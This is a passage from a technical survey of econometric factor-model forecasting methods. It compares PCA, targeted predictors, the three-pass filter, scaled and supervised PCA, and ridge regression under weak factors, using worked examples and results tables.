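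Choi forecasts at a twelve-month horizon, so these results are easier to compare with Ludvigson and Ng's than Fan and colleagues' results are. Choi describes simulations that correctly pair the factors only with outcomes already known at the forecast date. The macroeconomic data raise other doubts because they come from a single revised file. Choi also interpolated quarterly GDP to get monthly values, so the January figure depends on output in February and March.

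The large contribution of the forward-rate factor is also surprising, because Hoogteijling and colleagues found that it forecast much worse than the historical average after 1990. Choi's rolling window may explain some of the discrepancy. The weights on the five forward rates that make up the factor may also contribute. Choi does not make clear whether these were estimated once from the whole sample, which would have given every forecast some benefit of hindsight.

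### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Matrix-Variate Diffusion Index Models for Time Series Forecasting*, developed a method for data that form a table each month, for example with a row for each country and a column for each indicator. Ordinary PCA turns each table into one long list, while their method keeps the rows and columns and estimates a small table of factors with separate row and column loadings. In their simulations, larger tables gave more accurate factors but hardly affected the error in the forecasting coefficients, which fell only as the number of periods grew. They also report more accurate forecasts with real data. That improvement cannot be credited to the factor estimates alone, because they also changed the forecasting equation, giving it one coefficient for each row and each column of the factor table, and in one version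 dropped rows and columns weakly correlated with the target.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models*, did hold the forecasting model fixed. They studied panels with many more series than periods, where random variation distorts the eigenvectors that PCA relies on. Their method puts priors on the factors' directions, their strengths and the covariance of the idiosyncratic errors, then estimates all three together. In theory it converges no faster than PCA's eigenvectors, so any advantage must come from smaller errors at a given sample size.

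They used FRED-MD factors to forecast the excess returns of 12 US industry portfolios with a Bayesian vector autoregression. The estimation period was January 2018 to December 2021, only 48 months, and the test period was January to June 2022. Squaring the ratios of their root mean squared errors to PCA's gives these relative MSEs:

| Lags in the model | First month | First 3 months | All 6 months |
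|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The Bayesian factors did better in eight of the nine cases, by up to a third. But all nine come from one forecast date, and the columns overlap. The first column covers a single month, January 2022, in which the 12 portfolios would have shared much of their movement. The estimation period also includes the pandemic, which added extreme values to a very short sample. Kim and Lee's simulations measure how well each method recovers covariance matrices, not the accuracy of the factors, so they cannot show whether the forecasts improved because the factors were more accurate.

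## Bai and Ng's targeted predictors and later target-specific factors

Smoothed PCA may have improved bond forecasts by finding different factors, but like ordinary PCA, it estimates factors without using the variable being forecast. Ordinary PCA finds the combinations of series that explain most of the variation in the panel, so someone forecasting inflation and someone forecasting employment start with the same factors in the same order.

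Suppose two unrelated factors drive the panel, but the target, y_(t+h) = F_2t + ε_(t+h), depends only on the second. F_2 and ε each have variance 1. A forecaster who knows factor 1 exactly gets an R² of zero, while one with a poor estimate of factor 2 (v = 0.5) gets 33.3%, as in the earlier one-factor example.

Suppose 60 standardised series have a loading of 0.8 on factor 1 and another 40 have a loading of 0.5 on factor 2. Factor 1 explains 38% of the panel's variance and factor 2 explains 10%. The first principal component estimates factor 1 almost perfectly, with v = 0.01, and the second estimates factor 2 with v = 0.075. The R² is zero with the first component alone and 46.5% with both. Stock and Watson's forecasts of industrial production similarly needed the second factor.

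The simple remedy here is to keep both components, since an extra coefficient estimated from 200 months adds only about 0.5% of the noise variance to the MSE. But if the useful factor were the twentieth, twenty coefficients would add 10%, and the forecaster would have no reason to stop at twenty. Target-specific methods use the target's own history so that the useful factor comes earlier in the order.

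### Screening the series first

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, an article published in 2008, proposed choosing the series before extracting the factors. Their simplest version, hard thresholding, has three steps:

1. For each series in the panel, regress the target on that series and on four of the target's own lags, all dated h months earlier. Record the series' t-statistic.
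2. Keep the series whose t-statistic exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Bai and Ng tried 1.28, 1.65 and 2.58.
3. Apply PCA to the remaining series and forecast as usual.

The first step includes lags of the target because a forecaster can always use an autoregression, so another series is useful only if it adds predictive information to the target's own past.

Hard thresholding tests each series separately, so it can keep many near-duplicates, whereas soft thresholding selects from all the series jointly. The lasso, a soft-thresholding method, chooses coefficients β_i to minimise the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty, λΣ|β_i|. If the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, it shrinks each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.4, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.1 becomes zero. The elastic net adds a second penalty,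 λ_2Σβ_i², which makes it more likely to keep a group of similar series instead of arbitrarily picking one.

Bai and Ng used these methods only to rank the series. Their algorithm, least angle regression, starts with the series most correlated with the target and raises its coefficient until a second series is equally correlated with the part still unexplained. It then moves both coefficients together until a third series is equally correlated with what remains, and so on. Near-copies of a series already included enter late, because that series has already explained most of what they could. This limits the redundancy that Boivin and Ng had screened for directly. Bai and Ng applied PCA to the first 30 series in the ranking, since in their experience PCA works reasonably well with that many.

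### What targeting did for inflation

The panel contained 132 monthly US series for 1960–2003. The main target was the change in consumer price inflation, with forecasts for 1970–2003. Bai and Ng reselected the series every month, using only past data. The table gives MSEs relative to an autoregression with four lags.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on all 132 series | 0.973 | 0.653 | 0.597 | 0.492 |
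| Hard threshold, 1.28 | 0.961 | 0.630 | 0.641 | 0.548 |
| Hard threshold, 1.65 | 0.928 | 0.666 | 0.646 | 0.535 |
| Hard threshold, 2.58 | 0.945 | 0.682 | 0.669 | 0.541 |
| PCA on the 30 top-ranked series | 0.937 | 0.609 | 0.570 | 0.464 |
| The same, with squared series also eligible | 1.006 | 0.587 | 0.517 | 0.562 |
| Five top-ranked series, no factors | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.592 | 0.646 |

Hard thresholding improved forecasts one month ahead but made them worse at 12 and 24 months. With a t-statistic threshold of 1.65, it kept an average of 58 series at one month and 81 at 12 months. Bai and Ng infer that more series have predictive power at long horizons. But overlapping 12-month changes inflate t-statistics unless the standard errors allow for the overlap, and they do not mention an adjustment, so some of the extra series may have passed by chance.

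Using the 30 top-ranked series gave an MSE 4–7% below ordinary PCA's at every horizon, a modest gain reported without standard errors. The results for ordinary PCA should not depend on the threshold, but those reported with the strictest threshold are 0.609 at 12 months and 0.523 at 24, instead of 0.597 and 0.492. The gain from ranking is about twice this unexplained difference at 12 months, but no larger than it at 24. Making squared series eligible brought a larger gain of 13% at 12 months but raised the MSE at 24.

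The full panel would have given less noisy factors than a subset of series of the same quality. By the earlier rough formula, an average factor in a panel of 134 series has a v of 0.065, so a forecast can reach 94% of the attainable R². With thirty series of the same quality, v would be 0.29 and the forecast would reach only 78%. To do better than PCA on the full panel, the chosen series had to respond more strongly to the factors that move inflation.

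Bai and Ng also forecast growth in four measures of activity over twelve months:

| Target | PCA, 1970–2003 | 30 top-ranked series | Five top-ranked series, no factors | PCA, 1990–2000 | 30 top-ranked series, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.648 | 1.055 | 1.423 |
| Employment | 0.696 | 0.609 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 1.149 |
| Personal income | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 1.106 | 1.171 |
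| Retail sales | 0.726 | 0.765 | 0.685 | 1.158 | 1.154 |

Over the whole period, targeting improved the forecasts of everything except retail sales. For retail sales and personal income, five series entered directly did better than factors. But in the 1990s, targeting made the forecasts of industrial production and employment much worse. Bai and Ng suggest that targeting works because the chosen series can change as the economy does. The 1990s results show the risk of targeting, since forecasts that rely more heavily on past relationships with the target suffer more when those relationships change.

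### The three-pass regression filter

Instead of dropping series, a forecaster can give each one a weight that depends on its relation to the target. Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *The three-pass regression filter*, do this with ordinary regressions. In the simplest version, with one factor:

1. For each series, run a regression over time of the series on the target's later value. The slope measures how closely the series moves with what the target does next.
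2. For each month, regress that month's N data points on the N slopes. The coefficient is the estimated factor for that month.
3. Regress the target on the estimated factor, and forecast.

Series unrelated to the target have slopes near zero and contribute little. If the target depends on several factors, the forecaster can repeat the procedure with the first round's forecast errors in place of the target. Kelly and Pruitt prove that the forecasts converge to the best possible ones as N and T grow. The forecaster has to specify only the number of factors that matter for the target, not the number that drive the whole panel. In a 2013 study of the US stock market, Kelly and Pruitt extracted a single factor from the book-to-market ratios of many portfolios and reported an out-of-sample R² of 13% for annual returns.

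In a finite sample, chance correlations distort the weights. In the example with 60 and 40 series, the 60 irrelevant series should get no weight. But in 200 months factor 1 will have some chance correlation with the target, and all 60 series share it, so their weights err in the same direction and the errors do not average out. If each series' weight is its estimated covariance with the target, the distortion raises the error variance of the combined factor from 0.075 to about 0.22 and lowers the R² from 46.5% to about 41%. That is far better than PCA with one component, but worse than PCA with two.

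### Weighting all the components by their covariance with the target

Dias, Pinheiro and Rua (2008), in *Forecasting using targeted diffusion indexes*, keep every principal component and combine them into one predictor. The weight on component n, scaled to variance one, is

ω_n = cov(F̂_n, y_(t+h)) × μ_n/μ_1

where μ_n is the component's eigenvalue, which measures how much of the panel it explains. A component gets a large weight if it both predicts the target and explains much of the panel. Suppose the first component has a covariance of 0.1 with the target, and the second has a covariance of 0.5 but an eigenvalue only a quarter as large. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.125. The eigenvalue ratio limits the influence of small components, many of which will correlate with the target by chance.

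This index is closer to the three-pass filter than it looks. Multiplying each component by its covariance and its eigenvalue, then adding them up, gives the same result as weighting each original series by its own covariance with the target:

Σ_n μ_n cov(F̂_n, y_(t+h)) F̂_nt ∝ Σ_i cov(x_i, y_(t+h)) x_it

When the series are standardised, the right-hand side is also the one-factor three-pass estimate, apart from the constant in the second regression. The two therefore have the same weakness with 200 months of data.

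Dias and colleagues forecast ten US series twelve months ahead for 1970–2003, re-estimating everything each month. The benchmark is an autoregression with the number of lags chosen by an information criterion.

| Target | Ordinary factors, 1970–2003 | Targeted index, 1970–2003 | Ordinary factors, 1990–2003 | Targeted index, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.913 | 0.774 |
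| Industrial production | 0.593 | 0.507 | 1.094 | 0.843 |
| Private employment | 0.759 | 0.689 | 1.127 | 0.998 |
| Retail sales | 0.725 | 0.740 | 1.065 | 1.039 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.505 |
| Consumer prices | 1.746 | 1.384 | 3.148 | 2.369 |
| Consumer prices, with lags of inflation | 0.654 | 0.692 | 0.859 | 0.808 |

The targeted index beat ordinary factors for nine of the ten series. Dias and colleagues report that it lowered the relative MSE of those nine by an average of more than 13 percentage points. Over half of that comes from two consumer price indexes for which both methods did worse than the autoregression. Without them the average is about 7 points, still larger than most of the gains from Bai and Ng's ranking. For overall consumer prices, adding lags of inflation made both methods useful, and ordinary factors then did slightly better over the whole period.

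In the decade after 1990, the targeted index improved forecasts of industrial production, while Bai and Ng's 30 series made them much worse. One possible reason is that the index uses all 132 series, with weights that change gradually as data arrive, whereas selecting series by rank can add or drop whole series.

### Scaled PCA

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaled PCA*, add one step to the ordinary method. After the usual standardisation, scaled PCA rescales the series again, this time according to the target:

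1. Regress the target on each standardised series separately, and record the slope.
2. Multiply each series by its slope.
3. Apply PCA to the rescaled panel and forecast as usual.

In the online appendix to *Scaled PCA*, the slope for series i is φ_iβ plus sampling error, where φ_i is the series' loading on the relevant factor and β is that factor's coefficient in the target's equation. A series that responds only to irrelevant factors has a true slope of zero, so rescaling shrinks the series almost to zero.

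In the example panel, factor 1 has a total variance of 38 across the series and factor 2 has 10. After rescaling with slopes estimated from 200 independent months, these totals average about 0.4 and 2.6, so PCA extracts factor 2 first. This result is less secure when the target is a twelve-month change and the factors are persistent, because overlap between the changes can make the sampling variance of the slopes up to twelve times as large. At that limit, the totals average about 4.6 and 3.5, and factor 1, which is irrelevant to the target, again has the larger variance on average.

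Huang and colleagues show that scaled PCA forecasts better than PCA when the data meet certain conditions. In their simulations, it often did so even when those conditions failed, and it performed better "in general" when they applied it to macroeconomic forecasting. In an earlier version of the paper, *Scaled PCA* (2019), Huang, Jiang and colleagues forecast bond returns with real-time macroeconomic data. Targeted PCA and partial least squares, which the three-pass filter generalises, gave similar results, so the choice among these methods seems to have mattered less than using the target at all.

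### Supervised PCA

Screening once can miss a factor. Suppose the target depends on a strong factor and a weak one. The series most correlated with the target may all respond to the strong factor, and PCA on those series will not find the weak one. Stefano Giglio, Dacheng Xiu and Dake Zhang therefore repeat the screening, in a method they call supervised PCA:

1. Select the series most correlated with the target.
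2. Take the first principal component of the selected series as a factor.
3. Remove from the target, and from every series in the panel, the part that this factor explains.
4. Return to the first step with what is left, and stop when the remaining correlations are too small.

In the second round, the strong factor has been removed, so series that respond to the weak one can rank highest. The forecast uses all the factors found. In an application to US data, weak factors helped predict inflation, industrial production growth and changes in unemployment.

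*A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) combines these ideas by screening the series and then extracting regularised factors. It reports consistently better out-of-sample forecasts than linear regression and two forms of penalised regression.

### Screening with data from the future

All these methods use the target twice, first to build the factors and then to estimate their coefficients. If a researcher screens the series once on the whole sample and then runs an apparently out-of-sample test, the screening has already used the outcomes being forecast.

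The effect can be large. For example, a researcher might have 400 months of data on 132 independent series with no relation to the target. The researcher picks the 30 series whose sample correlations with the target are highest in absolute value, reverses the sign of those with negative correlations, and averages them.

| Months used to choose the series | Months used to estimate the coefficient | R² in months 201–400 |
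|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 1–200 | about 17% |
| 1–200 | 1–200 | about −21% |

In the first row, pure noise seems to forecast about as well as Ludvigson and Ng's factors did for two-year bonds. The researcher estimated the coefficient properly, but picked series that happened to correlate with the target in the test months too. In the second row, the selection no longer uses the test months, and the overfitting becomes visible. The effect would normally be smaller with economic series, because they are correlated with one another and so offer fewer independent chances of a coincidental match.

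The remedy is to repeat the screening inside each estimation window, as Bai and Ng did. With a twelve-month target, the screening regressions must also leave out the eleven outcomes that are not yet complete. Settings such as the number of series or the size of a penalty must also be chosen again within each window. Dias and colleagues tried a tuning parameter that controls how strongly the weights depend on the eigenvalues. Choosing its value with hindsight hardly improved most of their forecasts, so their results do not depend on a value that happened to work well.

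Repeating the screening removes the leak but not the overfitting. Even a significance test offers limited protection when the irrelevant series share a factor. In the example panel, an average of six of the 60 irrelevant series pass a threshold of 1.65. But they tend to pass or fail together, and in about one sample in nine, enough pass for factor 1 to remain the first component.

### When more accurate factors are more useful

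For uncorrelated factors with variance one, the avoidable part of the MSE is roughly

Σ_omitted α_j² + Σ_kept α_j² v_j/(1 + v_j) + kσ_ε²/T

where α_j is the target's coefficient on factor j and k is the number of factors kept. The first sum is the cost of leaving useful factors out, the second is the cost of noise in the factors kept, and the last term is the cost of estimating their coefficients. More accurate factors lower only the second sum. If the forecaster has already kept every factor that matters for the target, greater accuracy and greater usefulness coincide. In the example panel, leaving out factor 2 costs 1, while the noise in its estimate costs 0.07.

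They diverge most when few series respond to the useful factor. If only five series in the example had loadings of 0.5 on factor 2, its v would be 0.6 even with the best choice of series. PCA would probably fail to separate this factor from noise with 200 months of data. A method that found those five series would still achieve an R² of 31%, even though its factor would be much less accurate than the one PCA puts first.

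Giovannelli and Proietti (2014), in *On the Selection of Common Factors for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, trace the dispute over how often this happens in economic data back to the 1960s. Critics of unsupervised components say there is no logical reason why a target should depend on the largest ones, or why output and inflation should depend on the same ones. Defenders cite Einstein's remark that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean" and argue that the components that explain most of the economy's common movement should also predict its main variables.

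Giovannelli and Proietti tested this with 121 quarterly US series for 1959–2011 and eight targets. They computed all the components and kept those significantly related to the target after correcting for the number of tests. This correction is simpler than it would be for the original series because the components are uncorrelated. The results mostly supported the defenders, since the first few components held most of the useful information. But dropping some of those leading components sometimes improved the forecasts considerably, so a factor that is important for the panel can be useless for a particular target. Components far down the order contributed significantly only for real personal income.

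## Principal components against ridge regression when factors are weak

When PCA ranks a useful factor low, a forecaster can still include it by keeping more components or by using the target to reorder them. But if few series respond to the factor, PCA may mix it with noise or miss it altogether. Instead of estimating factors, the forecaster can put every series into a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (Boot and Keijsers, 2025) compares the two approaches in theory, in simulations and on US data.

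### Loading strength

With one factor and known loadings, the factor-error variance v is the noise variance divided by the sum of squared loadings, Σλ_i². Weak-factor theory concerns how fast this sum grows with the number of series, N. With several factors, the sum becomes the matrix Λ'Λ, and the assumption is that Λ'Λ/N^α tends to a fixed, invertible matrix, where the exponent α is the loading strength. A strong factor has α = 1, so doubling the number of series doubles the sum and halves v. At α = 0.5, halving v requires four times as many series.

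In a panel of 100 series, α = 0.5 gives a sum of squared loadings of about 10. This could come from ten series with a loading of one and ninety with a loading of zero, or from all 100 series with a loading of 0.32. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (2019) reports strong evidence that a large panel of US macroeconomic indicators contains local factors, which affect only some of the series.

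We cannot determine α from a single panel, because a sum of 10 could also come from a strong factor whose loadings all happen to be small. Distinguishing the two cases would require a few hundred more series.

### When PCA cannot find the factor

Onatski (2007), in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, studied the extreme case of α = 0, where the sum of squared loadings stays fixed while N and T grow in proportion. Write d for that sum divided by the noise variance. The squared correlation between PCA's estimate and the true factor then tends to

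(d² − N/T) / (d(d + 1))

if d is above √(N/T), and to zero otherwise. Since the rest of the estimate is unrelated to the factor, this is also the share of the attainable R² that a forecast can reach. When T is much larger than N it becomes d/(d + 1), which is the earlier 1/(1 + v) for known loadings.

| Strength d | Loadings known | T = 4N | T = N | T = N/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
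| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

PCA fails below the threshold because it estimates the factor as the combination of series with the most variance, and noise alone can produce a high-variance combination. In a large panel of unrelated series, each with a variance of one, the most variable combination has a sample variance of about (1 + √(N/T))², which is 4 when T = N and 7.5 when T = N/3. A factor below the threshold does not stand out from such chance combinations, so PCA returns one of them instead. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so the estimate is almost uncorrelated with the factor.

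The formula also implies that irrelevant data do more harm when a factor is weak. Adding 100 pure-noise series to a panel with N = T = 100 leaves d unchanged but doubles N/T. The share then falls from 0.50 to 0.33 for a factor with d = 2, but only from 0.90 to 0.89 for one with d = 10. The small drop for the stronger factor fits Boivin and Ng's finding that 40 noise series did almost no damage.

Onatski's derivation assumes normal errors that are independent across series and over time, and he published a more general version in 2012. In his simulations, the formula was already reasonably accurate with 40 series and 20 periods.

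If all the factors in a panel were strong, the eigenvalues should drop sharply after the last factor. Onatski looked for such a drop in 148 of Stock and Watson's series, but none of the first 20 eigenvalues was as much as 1.75 times the next. He concluded that the least influential factor has about as much effect on the panel as the strongest idiosyncratic movement, so the strong-factor theory may be unreliable here.

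### Between strong and undetectable

Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, an article published in 2023, covered the range between these extremes. They showed that the squared factor error, averaged over all months, shrinks like

1/N^α + (N^(1−α)/T)²

If N and T are of similar size, this goes to zero for any α above zero. But a forecaster needs the factor in the latest month, and their proof of convergence for a single month requires α above 1/3. Treating the estimated factors as known requires α above 1/2 and √T/N^α → 0. For 134 series and 480 months, that ratio is 0.16 at α = 1 but 0.71 at α = 0.7. If the factors differ in strength, the weakest one in the regression determines whether the conditions hold.

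A good fit to the panel does not show that the factors are estimated well enough to forecast the target. Bai and Ng found that the average error in the common components, λ_i'F_t, shrinks as fast with weak factors as with strong ones. A weak factor contributes little to most series, so a poor estimate of it barely affects the fit, even if the target depends heavily on it.

Boot and Keijsers used these results to work out how far the forecast is from the conditional mean. When N and T are of similar size, the error of the PCA forecast is of order

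N^(−α/2) + N^(−(3α−1)/2)

For N = 100, ignoring constants, the slower-shrinking of the two terms is 0.10 at α = 1, 0.25 at α = 0.6 and 0.63 at α = 0.4. The first term comes from averaging over a limited number of informative series. The second shrinks more slowly than the first when α is below 0.5, and at α = 1/3 it stops shrinking as the panel grows. At α = 0.4, making the panel a hundred times larger in both dimensions would only reduce the second term from 0.63 to 0.40.

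The second term arises when idiosyncratic errors persist from month to month. PCA's estimated loadings contain some of the past errors. If the current errors resemble the past ones, they are correlated with the mistakes in the loadings and do not average out. If the errors do not persist and the forecaster estimates the loadings without the latest month's data, the term disappears, and so does the requirement that α exceed 1/3.

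Convergence of the forecast is harder to guarantee in short samples. If T grows only like N^γ, with γ below 1, a sufficient condition is α > 1 − 2γ/3. With 100 series and 32 months, for example, γ is 0.75 and the condition becomes α > 0.5.

### Ridge regression and random projections

Ridge regression chooses coefficients on all N series to minimise the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty times the sum of squared coefficients. The penalty gives the problem a unique solution even when there are more series than months. Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient on each principal component by μ/(μ + penalty), where μ is the component's eigenvalue. PCA multiplies the coefficient by one if the forecaster keeps the component and by zero otherwise.

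Suppose three components have eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5. The last two columns show roughly how much each method adds to the MSE if the target depends on that component alone. These figures are based on a coefficient of 1 on the component when it is scaled to variance one, target noise with variance 1, and 100 months of data.

| Eigenvalue | Ridge weight | One-factor PCA weight | Extra MSE, ridge | Extra MSE, one-factor PCA |
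|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.01 |

Ridge does slightly worse than PCA when the largest component is the useful one, and far better when PCA drops the useful one. Keeping all three components would add only 0.03 to the MSE here, but in a panel with a hundred components, keeping them all would add about as much as the target's own noise.

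Random projections produce similar weights on the components. The forecaster forms k averages of the whole panel with randomly drawn weights, regresses the target on them, and makes a forecast. The forecaster then repeats this with new random weights, a thousand times in Boot and Keijsers' application, and averages the forecasts, which removes most of the randomness. Components with a large variance influence almost every random average, so they keep most of their weight, while those with a small variance lose much of theirs.

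Both methods require the forecaster to choose how much to shrink, but not how many factors to use. In Boot and Keijsers' notation the ridge penalty is NT/k, and a larger k means less shrinkage in both methods. A weaker factor needs a larger k to receive the same weight, and a larger k also gives more weight to noise. For example, if N = T = 100 and the factor has α = 0.5, again ignoring constants, ridge with k = 10 gives the factor a weight of 0.50 and each pure-noise component a weight of 0.09. Raising k to 30 increases these weights to 0.75 and 0.23.

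This trade-off slows ridge's convergence. Boot and Keijsers proved that both methods converge under the same conditions as PCA and, when the loadings are strong, at the same rate. Their result for ridge improved on an earlier one by Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin, which had suggested slower convergence even with strong loadings. With weaker loadings and N and T of similar size, the second error term becomes N^(−(3α−1)/4). For N = 100 that is 0.40 at α = 0.6 and 0.79 at α = 0.4, so in theory PCA should be more accurate. If the idiosyncratic errors do not persist, ridge can converge more slowly than PCA only when N grows faster than T.

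### Simulations with and without persistent errors

Boot and Keijsers simulated panels with two factors and between 100 and 500 series and periods. They measured each forecast's squared distance from the conditional mean, averaged over 5,000 samples. PCA had the advantage of using the correct number of factors, while ridge and random projections used whichever value of k gave the most accurate forecasts in hindsight.

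When the idiosyncratic errors were independent over time, PCA was the most accurate method at every loading strength and sample size, and its lead grew as the loadings weakened. Ridge and random projections were indistinguishable in accuracy. With strong loadings, ridge's error relative to PCA's levelled off as the panel grew. With weaker loadings, it kept rising with the number of series but not with the number of periods, as the theory predicts.

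Boot and Keijsers then gave the errors an autocorrelation of 0.7. The accuracy of ridge regression and random projections hardly changed, but PCA became much less accurate when the factors were weak and the sample was small. They suggest that a noise component can rank above a factor, so that PCA keeps the noise and drops the factor, while ridge gives both a similar weight.

A rough calculation supports them. At α = 0.5 and N = T = 100, each factor in their design has d = 5. By Onatski's formulas, its eigenvalue should be about 7.2 times the noise variance. In the same units, the largest eigenvalue from noise alone is about 4 when the errors are independent, but about 9.3, larger than the factor's, when they have an autocorrelation of 0.7. At N = T = 500, the factor's eigenvalue rises to about 13 while the largest noise eigenvalue stays at about 9.3, so PCA can find the factor again.

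Keeping more components helped, as we would expect if this explanation is right. With weak loadings, the best number of components in hindsight was much larger than two, and using it removed most of PCA's deterioration. Ridge and random projections still did better in small samples, but at α = 0.5 the error of PCA with the larger number of components fell faster as the sample grew.

### Tests on FRED-MD and FRED-QD

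On real data, Boot and Keijsers forecast 127 monthly variables from the January 2024 vintage of FRED-MD and scored the forecasts for 1980–2023. Every regression included four lags of the target. They chose the number of factors (up to 50), the ridge penalty and the number of random averages based on the accuracy of past forecasts, starting in 1970. To vary T while holding N fixed, they used rolling windows ranging from a third of N to four-thirds of N, or about 43 to 170 months.

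PCA was the more accurate method for only about 10% of the variables when the window was slightly longer than N (T = 7N/6). That share rose to close to 40% when T was a third of N, though not perfectly steadily, and it never reached a majority.

The direction agrees with the theory, but chance could also explain it. If short windows make every method inaccurate, chance plays a larger part in deciding which method wins, and PCA's share would drift towards 50% even if PCA had no advantage. A share above 50% would have ruled out this explanation.

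Results for individual variables add a little evidence. Boot and Keijsers used the Diebold–Mariano statistic, the average difference in squared errors divided by its standard error, with positive values favouring ridge. For most variables, the statistic moved in PCA's favour as the window shortened, with the clearest exception in housing. For one measure of industrial production, it went from 1.30 with the longest window to −1.40 with the shortest, though neither value was significant. For the price of consumer durables, PCA was significantly better when the window was shorter than five-sixths of N, but about three of the 127 variables would favour PCA significantly by chance.

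A second experiment kept the window at ten years and changed the frequency of the data. It compared three-month-ahead forecasts from 120 monthly observations with one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 40 quarterly observations, using 102 variables that appear in both FRED-MD and its quarterly companion, FRED-QD.

| Data | PCA more accurate than ridge | PCA more accurate than random projections |
|---|---|---|
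| Monthly, T = 120 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Quarterly, T = 40 | 19.6% | 18.6% |

The results again shift in PCA's favour, but by only seven variables against ridge and 13 against random projections. The experiment also changes more than the ratio of T to N, because quarterly averaging smooths out some of the monthly noise in each series, which could make the factors easier to estimate.

### Why the better rate often lost

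A convergence rate describes how fast an error shrinks, but not how large it is at the start. At α = 0.6, PCA's error shrinks like N^(−0.3) and ridge's like N^(−0.2). If the constant multiplying PCA's rate were twice ridge's, PCA would become more accurate than ridge only at about 1,000 series and 1,000 months (85 years) of data.

The constants could easily favour ridge in US data, where many idiosyncratic errors are persistent and the eigenvalues decline gradually. The ranking of components is then unreliable, and any cut-off risks dropping something useful. The factor model may also be wrong. If the target depends partly on movements specific to a few series, PCA discards most of that information, while ridge keeps some of it. Boot and Keijsers cite a proof that ridge is optimal in a version of the model where the idiosyncratic errors also help predict the target.

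Boot and Keijsers' results seem to conflict with those of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, who found no average gain from replacing PCA with penalised regression on FRED-MD. One possible reason is that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues measured the size of the gains for five leading indicators, while Boot and Keijsers counted wins, many of them narrow, across more than a hundred series. A method can win often by small margins and still improve forecasts little on average.

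More accurate loadings help most when factors are weak. Onatski's formula implies that with T = N, knowing the loadings perfectly would raise the share of the attainable R² from 0.50 to 0.67 for a factor with d = 2, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 for one with d = 10. However, weak factors are also the ones a forecaster is most likely to mistake for noise and leave out. To avoid this, the forecaster can use the target to look for them, or shrink every component instead of keeping some and dropping the rest. A new estimator that beats PCA should therefore also be compared with ridge regression, since on this evidence PCA is often easier to beat.

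### Correcting the coefficients

A researcher can also keep the factor estimates and correct the regression coefficients for the shrinkage that noisy factors cause. The split-panel correction by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, was designed with weak factors in mind. If all the factors have strength α, the bias relative to sampling error is of order √T/N^α, so it grows as the factors weaken. Mixing factors of different strengths makes the bias worse. With 100 series and two factors of strength 0.8, N^(−α) is 0.025. If one of the factors is strong instead, the corresponding term rises to N^(−0.7), or 0.040.

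Weak factors also make the correction less effective, because halving the panel then multiplies the bias by 2^α instead of doubling it. The correction leaves a fraction 2 − 2^α of the bias, which is zero at α = 1, about a quarter at α = 0.8 and about half at α = 0.6.

In simulations the correction still removed much of the bias, but it made the estimates somewhat more variable when the factors were very weak. Its effect on significance tests was mixed. With 100 series, 100 periods and factors of strength 0.8 and 0.6, a nominal 5% test wrongly found an irrelevant observed predictor significant 7.3% of the time before the correction and 5.1% after it. For an irrelevant second factor, the rate rose from 6.1% to 7.9%.

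Jiang and colleagues illustrated the method with Ludvigson and Ng's bond data for 1982–2002. They regressed the two-year bond's excess return over the following year on three factors from 131 macroeconomic series and on Cochrane and Piazzesi's forward-rate factor. The correction raised the coefficient on the first factor from 0.47 to 0.49 and on the second from 0.13 to 0.19. Before the correction, they could reject the hypothesis that these two coefficients are equal at the 10% level (t = 1.75), but afterwards they could not (t = 1.55).

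The R² was 0.14 with and without the correction. Least squares already gives the best in-sample fit that these estimated factors allow, so changing the coefficients could not have raised the R². Jiang and colleagues did not test out-of-sample forecasts, and the earlier one-factor example gives little reason to expect the correction to improve them.

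## Unstable relationships, window length and tests of accuracy

Every method so far estimates the loadings and coefficients from past data. If the economy has since changed, the forecaster must decide how much of that data to use. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2018 should use the last 30 years of data or the last 10.

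Suppose the forecaster observes a single factor, the factor and the target's noise each have variance 1, and the coefficient has risen steadily by 1 over 600 months. An estimate from the latest R months has a sampling variance of about 1/R, and it lags behind the current coefficient by R/1200. The extra MSE is the variance plus the squared lag:

| Window R | Sampling error | Outdated data | Total extra MSE |
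|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 90 months | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 240 months | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 600 months | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.252 |

With a constant coefficient, the longest window would have been best.

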